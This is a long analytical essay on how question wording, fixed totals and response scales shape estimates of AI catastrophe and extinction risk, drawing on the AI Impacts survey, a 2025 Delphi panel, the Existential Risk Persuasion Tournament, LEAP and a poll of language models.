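The comparison between the direct questions is much more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned to a version. Human inability to control AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't exceed the probability in the general question. Yet the question about control had the 10% median, and its mean was 3.2 points higher. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of 1.2 points for that difference, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The control question also had the higher mean in 2022 (20.5% versus 15.7%), but those groups were too small for the difference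 to be significant on its own.

The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% even though the share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%.

Unpacking, which raises estimates by drawing attention to particular possibilities, is a plausible cause. "Future AI advances" doesn't indicate how anyone would die or lose power, while "human inability to control" AI at least identifies what would go wrong. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates for the parts added up to 164%, but this result is more extreme because a single part exceeds the whole. Costello and Watts's noise model can't produce this result if both questions have the same error rate, because the errors raise small probabilities but on average still leave the less likely event with the lower estimate.

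Some respondents may have taken the question about "human inability to control" AI to mean, "If humans can't control these systems, how likely is that to cause a catastrophe?" That probability can reasonably be higher than the overall risk. Asking for the probability that humans lose control of AI *and* that this causes a catastrophe would remove the ambiguity.

Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. If everyone had answered both questions in a row, many would probably have noticed the inconsistency and adjusted an answer, which would have hidden the effect of the wording.

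AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to set a minimum for the general risk, arguing that people who put the risk within 100 years at 5% must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. By the same argument, the question about control would set the minimum at 10%, but the median answer to the general question was 5%. Either the general wording led people to overlook a risk they would take seriously if reminded, or the specific wording led them to exaggerate it or to answer a different question. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

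The 100-year limit lowered the mean, as logic requires, but only by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Respondents may think most of the danger comes this century, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

### Larger wording effects in the same survey

Wording had much larger effects on forecasts of *when* AI would reach human level. The researchers asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half by what year it would reach certain probabilities. Both sets of answers should describe the same beliefs. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

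The gap was even wider when some respondents forecast the automation of every task and others the automation of every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The people who forecast occupations had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have drawn their attention to obstacles, much as naming a threat draws attention to it. But the questions also differed in their assumptions, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

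The researchers also tested a wording change that made no detectable difference to the answers. When they asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, they gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems.

Grace and colleagues count the large framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and they point to another study in which asking the public for odds of "1 in X" changed estimates of AI risk far more. A change of wording can easily produce a difference as large as the one between the 9% and the 16.2%.

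Comparisons across surveys are even harder. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the general one. This is three times the AI researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, saw an added remark about AI advancing "unimpeded", and picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number. The ranges might have pulled answers toward the middle, but the other differences make it impossible to tell by how much.

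### Putting the general question to language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was higher than the researchers' (10% versus 5%), but their mean was lower (10.2% versus 16.2%).

When the models had to choose one main cause, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time, competitive pressure 10%, organizational failures 1% and malicious use almost never. These percentages count first choices rather than shares of the risk, because with four options a cause can rank first with barely more than 25% of the risk.

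If the models had divided 100% among the causes instead, the average share for loss of control could have been anywhere from about 22% to about 94%. It would be at the low end if the models that chose it gave it just over 25% and the rest gave it nothing, and at the high end if those that chose it gave it 100% and the rest gave it just under 50%. For a model that puts the overall risk at 10%, those shares would mean a 2.2% or a 9.4% risk from loss of control. Malicious use could have averaged nearly 50% without being any model's first choice, so the lack of first choices doesn't mean that the models considered it negligible.

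The causes also overlapped. Kauk's description of competitive pressure included companies or armies that "cede control to AIs" because their rivals might do so first. A model that predicted this could have chosen either competitive pressure or loss of control. Kauk randomized the order of the causes, so loss of control's lead did not come from always being listed first.

The models' answers also cannot replace those of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, and their training data may well have included the results of this survey. If so, using their answers to check the researchers' estimates would be circular. The 241 answers are also not independent, since developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to shape their behavior, so adding more models would make the average more precise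 but would not base it on better information.

The models' estimates also varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Surveying models in place of researchers would therefore hide much of the disagreement among researchers.

Even the AI models' average estimate depends on which models a study includes. In Kauk's statistical model, the typical estimate rises from 7.0% for the cheapest AI models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk suggests they may understand their own abilities better, but the data can't confirm this.

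Language models could still be an inexpensive way to find confusing questions before a survey goes out. They would be a poor way to measure partition dependence in experts, because an expert's answers might change with the list even if a model's did not.

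## A 2025 panel that rated 24 AI risks one by one

AI Impacts used a fixed total in one question and separate estimates in another, and Saeri and colleagues combined the two approaches. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries to consider 24 AI risks one at a time and, for each, divide 100 points among five levels of harm. The results, published in June 2026, imply at least two AI catastrophes by 2030 if taken at face value.

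The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

### A fixed total inside each separate estimate

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the question and the definitions of the five levels of harm. Experts judged how likely each level was over the next five years under "business as usual", meaning no new safeguards specific to AI. They then answered again, assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

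| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The full definitions cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level reached by any one harm, which makes the levels mutually exclusive. The levels are also nearly exhaustive, although a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

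An expert who raised the probability of a catastrophic outcome from cyberattacks had to lower the probabilities of milder ones, but not the estimates for any other risk. The list of severity levels could therefore distort the estimate for each risk, and the 24 estimates could add up to an implausibly high total.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

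| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | At least 5% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With precautions, it put only five above 10%, but it still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

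### What the 24 probabilities imply together

Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more give at least

18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%

or 2.1 catastrophes in five years. (The 5% comes from the scenario with precautions, and business as usual should be no safer.) Replacing the 10% minimum with the published figure for each risk that has one raises the total to at least 2.6.

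Expected values add up whether or not the risks are related, but the chance of *at least one* catastrophe depends on how they are related. If the 24 risks were independent, that chance would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion. They did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the categories overlap and that readers should not combine the figures.

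Correlation alone could lower the 89% to 25%. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI turns out to be extremely dangerous. If it does, each of the 18 larger risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the six smaller ones has a 20% chance. Otherwise, none of them causes one. Each risk still has an overall probability of 10% or 5%, and the expected number of catastrophes is still 2.1. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%, because they would all happen in the scenario where AI is extremely dangerous, with about eight expected in that case.

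If the panel's average probabilities are consistent with one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest average for any single risk, to 100%.

### One catastrophe under several headings

The 2.1 may count the same catastrophe more than once because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues published a selection of the experts' written comments, and several cite the same events as evidence for different risks. The war in Ukraine appears under disinformation, dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Losses from scams appear under both false information and fraud.

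Some of the 24 risks also cause others. One expert gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to racing between developers and to unsafe deployment, and offered autonomous weapons as an example. A catastrophe involving such weapons could count under governance failure, competitive dynamics, weapons and dangerous capabilities. Another expert gave "lack of transparency" a low chance of harm because its effects belonged under the risks it leads to. If the average catastrophe counted under four headings, the total of 2.1 catastrophes would fall to about 0.5.

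The study is inconsistent about whether the categories in its list of risks are mutually exclusive. The supplement says the researchers chose the list partly because its creators had designed the categories to be mutually exclusive. The main paper says the creators put each risk in its most relevant category and did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive.

### Nobody gave all 24 answers

Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, about eight each on average. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The 210% total therefore combines answers from different groups of people and may not match what any one expert believes.

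Suppose every expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe to each of the eight risks they know best and would give 2% to each of the other 16. Since only the 10% answers count, the published average for every risk is 10%, and the 24 averages sum to 240%, even though each expert's own estimates would sum to only 112%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. They could have checked for this by asking each expert to rate a few unfamiliar risks as well.

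The panelists were also not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and forecasters have tended to give lower estimates of extreme outcomes.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's definition of a catastrophe includes events much less dramatic than a million deaths, so two by 2030 is less absurd than it may sound. A loss of $100 billion over five years qualifies. That is $20 billion a year, and experts commented that AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks already cost more. Another expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the harm would count as catastrophic even if AI benefited society overall.

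The question doesn't specify whether to add up losses over the five years or look for a single disaster, or whether to subtract harm that would have happened without AI. One expert raised the second problem using the example of medical software that underestimates how ill some patients are, so that they miss out on kidney transplants. It is unclear whether the survey should count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the likely alternative would have caused.

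When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the study in the forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Asking some experts about cyberattacks in general would be a useful check. If they give about the same answer as experts asked about cyberattacks that use AI, the original figure probably includes a lot of harm that AI doesn't cause.

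### How far five levels could raise the catastrophic figure

An equal split across five levels gives each one 20%. The tendency toward equal shares therefore can't explain why dangerous capabilities got 21.5%, but it could partly explain the figures for most other risks.

With precautions, the catastrophic figure for competitive dynamics was 7%, so the average pull weight (λ) for that question was at most five times that, or 35%. The table shows what experts' own views would have been if λ were 20%. It also includes the possibility of an equal share of 33%.

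| Catastrophic harm from | Stated | Own view, equal share 20% | Own view, equal share 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.9% | 18.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| False information | 12.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| A risk at exactly 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities, with precautions | 12% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Competitive dynamics, with precautions | 7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

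The last column is needed because some experts thought events had already ruled out the lowest levels. One gave negligible harm 0% because AI had already caused losses of more than $10,000. Another gave negligible and minor harm 0.1% each because AI-assisted disinformation had already led to deaths. By the usual bound, the first expert's λ is zero and the second's is at most 0.5%. But the bound would not detect any pull toward equal shares if they crossed out the levels that were no longer possible and split 100% equally among the rest as a starting point. With three levels left, catastrophic harm would start at 33%.

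Other answers show no sign of this. An expert on discrimination gave 70% to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and nothing to catastrophic harm. The published comments are a selection, so they can't show how common each pattern was, but the study's data are public, and counting the zeros at each level would be a good start on finding out.

If λ were 20% and the equal share were 20%, the minimum expected number of catastrophes would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4. The pull toward equal shares could matter more for the finding that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm even with precautions. If λ were 25%, every risk would be given at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even if the experts thought such harm was impossible.

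Experts are most likely to stay near equal shares when they don't know how to apply a scale. The risk called "AI welfare", which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, is a likely example. None of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the definitions for human rights. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgment about the risk.

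The pull would also make precautions look less effective than experts think they are. With precautions, the stated risk from competitive dynamics falls by 58%, from 16.6% to 7%. If λ and the equal share were both 20%, the experts' own estimate would fall by 76%.

After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, which created the gap around $50 billion. They considered adding a sixth level to close the gap but decided it would make the survey too demanding. A sixth level would have reduced the equal share to 16.7%. With a λ of 20%, this would have lowered each catastrophic figure by about 0.7 points and the sum of all 24 by 16 points, not counting any effect of the new definitions.

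Some experts may have set their catastrophic figures too low because they misread the question. One wrote of "frequent minor harms, with occasional substantial/severe cases", which sounds like a forecast of how often each level of harm will occur. Suppose someone expects 1,000 incidents, exactly one of them catastrophic. Dividing the points by frequency would give catastrophic harm 0.1%, but the correct answer is 100% because the worst outcome is certain to be catastrophic.

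### Why the severity ranking differs from the catastrophic ranking

The study ranks risks by average severity, not by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* scores negligible harm as 1, minor harm as 2 and so on up to 5 for catastrophic harm, then averages these scores, weighted by the probability of each level. A risk with 20% on every level scores 3.

This scoring treats every step between levels as equal, although the higher steps represent much larger increases in harm. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophic harm and an 80% chance of negligible harm scores 1.8, while a risk that is certain to kill between 1 and 99 people scores 3. But if the catastrophic harm were deaths, the lower-scoring risk would kill more than 200,000 people on average.

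The choice of measure affects which risks look most important. False information ranks fifth by severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, while misaligned AI is outside the top five despite a chance of about 17%. The top five severity scores are also very close. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all score 3.49, and false information scores 3.44.

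### What "choose three" measures

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust, came eighth on this list but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because prominent risks come to mind even when they are outside people's expertise, or because experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

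Limiting each expert to three choices may also have contributed. The choices show which risks were in an expert's top three, but not how far those were ahead of the fourth. A risk that every expert ranked fourth would never be chosen, while one that 20% ranked first and everyone else ranked last would finish close to the top. Overreliance could have come eighth because a minority worried about it a great deal.

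Limiting experts to three choices loosely resembles a fixed total, since the percentages can't add up to more than 300%. People choosing three of the 24 risks at random would pick each one 12.5% of the time. As in a fixed-total allocation, the result depends on how the list divides the risks, but here splitting a risk can push it down the ranking. "Disinformation and influence" and "loss of consensus reality" both concern damage to what the public believes. As a single option, they would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people chose both. The combined option would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless at least 16.9% of all experts had chosen both, which is about three quarters of those who chose disinformation.

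The experts also interpreted "most concerned" differently. One left out risks that governments and companies would probably bring under control, and picked overreliance because it develops silently and is hard to reverse. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because people would neglect it. Others looked for harms already happening, or weighed likelihood against scale. So an expert could reasonably rate overreliance as less severe than most risks and still put it in the top three.

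Finally, the two rankings come from different groups of people. Everyone could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only the 111 people who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Perhaps the other 161 worried about it more because they knew less about it. Or specialists may have chosen their own subject, which would favor risks with many specialists. That can't explain the whole ranking, because the top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, had only 84 specialists, while lack of transparency had the most. Comparing the choices of the 111 with those of the other 161 would show which group put overreliance in eighth place.

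## Forecasting tournaments that ask for each risk and for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants gave separate estimates for AI, nuclear war and other sources of disaster, and another for disaster from any cause. The Delphi panel never estimated the chance that at least one of its 24 risks would end in catastrophe.

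About half the participants were experts on these subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. Participants discussed the questions in teams and wrote out their reasons. Nobody will know the right answers for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

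### Comparing the sum with the total

A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' totals.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, experts |
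|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | – | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – | – |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – | – |
| *Sum of the rows above* | 7.98% | 0.47% | – | – |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.

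The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe sum to about one point less than their median for any cause. Causes missing from the list could account for that. The gap for extinction is harder to explain, because the sum is less than half the total. This is the opposite of subadditivity, in which the parts add up to more than the whole. Overlap between the risks can't be the reason, since it makes the sum larger relative to the total. To explain the gap, unlisted causes would have to contribute 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave to AI, the largest risk on the list. Perhaps some people wrote 1% for the total because it is a familiar way to say "very unlikely".

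The gap could also be an artifact of adding medians. Here are three invented forecasters, each perfectly consistent, with two possible sets of answers about nuclear war:

| | AI | Nuclear war, same ranking | Total | Nuclear war, different ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| Third | 2% | 1% | 3% | 0.07% | 2.07% |
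| Median | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.07% | 1.1% |

The medians for AI and nuclear war sum to 0.47% whether or not the same forecasters worry most about both. The median total is also 0.47% if they do, but 1.1% if different forecasters worry about each risk. In the real tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and disease. This should make the artifact smaller, but we can't tell from the medians by how much.

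The experts' columns also mix different groups, since about 30 AI experts supplied the AI figures while the totals cover experts in every field. The proper check is to add up each person's estimates for the individual risks and compare the sum with that person's own total.

The Forecasting Research Institute did a similar calculation for a later group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular surveys since June 2025. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI and of a catastrophe from any cause, using the tournament's 10% threshold. The institute divided the first probability by the second for each respondent. For the median expert, AI accounted for 67% of the risk this century if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

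These ratios of AI risk to total risk resemble conditional shares, but nobody had to split 100%, so a longer list of threats could not have pulled them toward equal shares. A ratio above 100% would reveal a contradiction, but errors that leave it between 0% and 100% would go unnoticed, because any ratio in that range is logically possible. For example, the ratio will be too high if the phrase "any cause" is so vague that it brings too few disasters to mind. Some experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. They might count an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe even if they would not call AI its primary cause.

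LEAP also asked directly about at least one smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. These imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% by 2030 for catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" alone. The Delphi question may have let experts add up many small losses, whereas LEAP asked about a single event.

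### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the probability of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

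The organizers had changed both the response scale and the examples. In the comments on the announcement, one reader thought that "1 in X" would lower the answers by itself, because people associate odds with lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed an experiment that would separate the two explanations. Some people would get percentages with examples of rare events, and others would get "1 in X" with examples of common ones, such as a die landing on five.

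The 5% may be too high, but 1 in 15 million is probably too low, because the superforecasters' estimate for asteroids and other non-human causes alone was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's new median was also close to one of the examples, the newborn president, so people may have used the examples to decide how large a number to give.

The proportion of the risk that people attributed to AI hardly changed:

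| | Extinction, any cause | Extinction from AI | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Public, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it isn't any group's median share. The highest absolute estimate for AI in the table is 900,000 times the lowest, but the shares all fall between 38% and 50%. People seem to have a rough sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but much less sense of how large the risk from AI is.

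Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a minuscule probability. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were failed attempts to express tiny probabilities too. If examples of rare events caused a lasting drop in estimates, people who had thought hard about the subject should give lower ones, since they would already have met such examples. In the survey, their estimates were similar or slightly higher. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the drop had been observed only once, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable.

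The last point is the most convincing, given how low the new answers were. The argument about whole numbers rules out rounding, but people may still have inferred from the percentage scale what a normal answer looks like. The public's median was 5% on that scale, and people from the same sample then gave 1 in 15 million. The comparison with people who had thought more is also weak evidence, because reading about AI doesn't teach anyone to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 million, and people who are already worried may read more about it.

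An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, told readers that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament itself, because most experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader pointed out that even if the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their estimates would mean something very different.

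No experiment on the tournament's participants has settled this. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The institute made better methods a research goal in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* and still listed them as future work in 2025.

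### Small numbers in each format

Experts answering a fixed-total question don't have to give tiny numbers, because they assume that the catastrophe has happened. An expert can say that AI accounts for 40% of the risk without deciding whether the risk is 5% or 1 in 15 million. To get absolute probabilities, researchers still have to ask for the overall probability, and any error the response scale causes in that answer affects the estimate for every threat. A 40% share would put the risk from AI at 2% with the first total and at about 1 in 37 million with the second.

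The advantage is that the problem affects only one question. A funder choosing between AI threats can use the shares alone, but a government setting its total AI safety budget also needs to know how big the risk is.

Separate estimates can show much larger differences between threats than shares of a fixed 100% do. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was about 210 times their median for natural pathogens. If they had instead split 100% among the five sources in the table, starting from shares proportional to their medians and applying a pull weight (λ) of 20%, they would have given AI 69% and natural pathogens 4.3%, a ratio of about 16.

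Their separate estimates show almost no linear pull toward equal shares. In the linear model, a yes-or-no answer can't be below half the pull weight λ, so a median answer of 0.0018% means the median λ is at most 0.0036%. By the same rule, the public's λ for extinction from AI could be as high as 4% when they answered in percentages, but at most 1 in 15 million when they answered "1 in X". So λ is not a fixed trait of the people answering. All of these answers could still contain a pull in log-odds, which moves small numbers closer to 50% without setting a minimum.

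The tournament asked participants to divide fixed totals of resources, but not of probability. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Participants answered before and after the tournament. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each resource both times, except that after the tournament, superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

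Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded. They also thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. A researcher who treated the split of the money as a split of the risk would have misread their views.

### What 38 resolved questions say about catastrophe

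By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than the public sample, but individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

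Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. They had forecast results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

This error affects the risk estimates, because participants thought more advanced AI would be more dangerous. During the tournament, the superforecasters who also answered a later survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% if AI could fully substitute for human labor by 2070. This is still below the 2% that the AI experts who answered the survey had given during the tournament, without that assumption. Faster progress than the superforecasters expected would therefore not be enough to make them agree with the experts.

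People who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Earlier results had seemed to favor the low estimates, since participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried. The five AI experts who were best at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that group was very small, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with one another for years.

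The resolved questions are also weak evidence about whether a probability such as 0.38% is right. If all 38 had concerned independent rare events, the chance that none happened would be 87% with a 0.38% probability for each event, and still 31% with a 3% probability for each. A forecaster who always dismisses disasters will look good on questions about rare events until one happens. The rule that nothing changes did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

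### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included a fixed-total question about AI progress. The question described three scenarios for 2030: "slow", in which AI is a capable assistant; "moderate", in which it is an effective collaborator; and "rapid", in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average expert gave 23% to "rapid" and 28% to "slow". The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance experts saw of rapid progress.

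The question had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference. It had chosen the unusual wording so that it could score the answers by counting the panelists' votes, even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

A predicted vote share can differ from a probability even when the expert reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of panelists will recognize the correct scenario, and that 10% will choose each of the other two. If the expert gives a scenario probability p, the expected vote share is

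0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 10% + 0.7p

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should therefore answer 24%. The formula is the same as the linear model with three options and a λ of 30%, so expected disagreement among the voters has the same effect as a pull toward equal shares. Under these assumptions, the average answer of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 19%. At least one participant admitted answering as though the question asked for a probability, so the published average may combine two different quantities.

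*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios but asked people for their own probabilities. Economists gave an average of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress, well above the 28% from LEAP's experts. The change of wording probably explains little of this gap, because under the assumptions above, an economist who gave slow progress a 38.6% chance would predict a 37% vote share for it. The two surveys also asked different people, and economists may expect slower progress than LEAP's experts do.

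Another LEAP question shows how a fixed total can help track changes of opinion. Panelists spread 100% over the levels of impact AI might have by 2040, on a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

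If λ stayed the same, equal shares contributed the same amount to both averages, so subtracting one average from the other leaves 1 − λ times the real change. With a λ of 30%, a measured rise of 0.20 levels would mean that the experts' own views rose by about 0.29 levels. But if the panelists had become more confident and λ had fallen, their answers would have moved away from equal shares even if their views had not changed. This would also have raised the average, because most of the scale lies below level 8.

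## Which format is more accurate when the answers are known

The tournament's 38 resolved questions show how accurate the participants were, but not whether another format would have made them more accurate. Only an experiment that scored both formats could show that. Most of the scored research is less direct. Researchers collect separate estimates, adjust them to add up correctly, and compare their accuracy before and after the adjustment.

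### Why the nearest coherent answers always score better

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent forecast can be adjusted to a coherent one that has a better Brier score whatever the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50%, 40% and 30% to three events, exactly one of which will happen. These add up to 120%. The closest three numbers that add up to 100% come from subtracting 6.67 points from each, which gives 43.3%, 33.3% and 23.3%. Many researchers divide each number by the total instead, which gives 41.7%, 33.3% and 25%. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

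| Event that happens | Original answers | After subtracting | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.514 |
| Second | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.681 |
| Third | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.847 |

Subtracting lowers the score by 0.013 in every row. To see why, plot the three probabilities as a point in space. The forecasts that add up to 100% form a flat triangle with one corner for each outcome, such as (1, 0, 0) if the first event happens. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the event that happened. The original forecast lies above the triangle, and subtracting the same amount from each number drops it straight down onto the surface. By Pythagoras's theorem,

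squared distance before = squared distance after + (length of the drop)²

The squared length of the drop is 3 × 0.0667² = 0.013, and this is the improvement for every corner.

The same forecaster could also lose money for certain. Someone who thinks 50, 40 and 30 cents are fair prices for three tickets, each of which pays $1 if its event happens, would spend $1.20 on all three and get back exactly $1. In *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) credit the mathematician Bruno de Finetti with showing that the betting test and the Brier score require the same forecasts.

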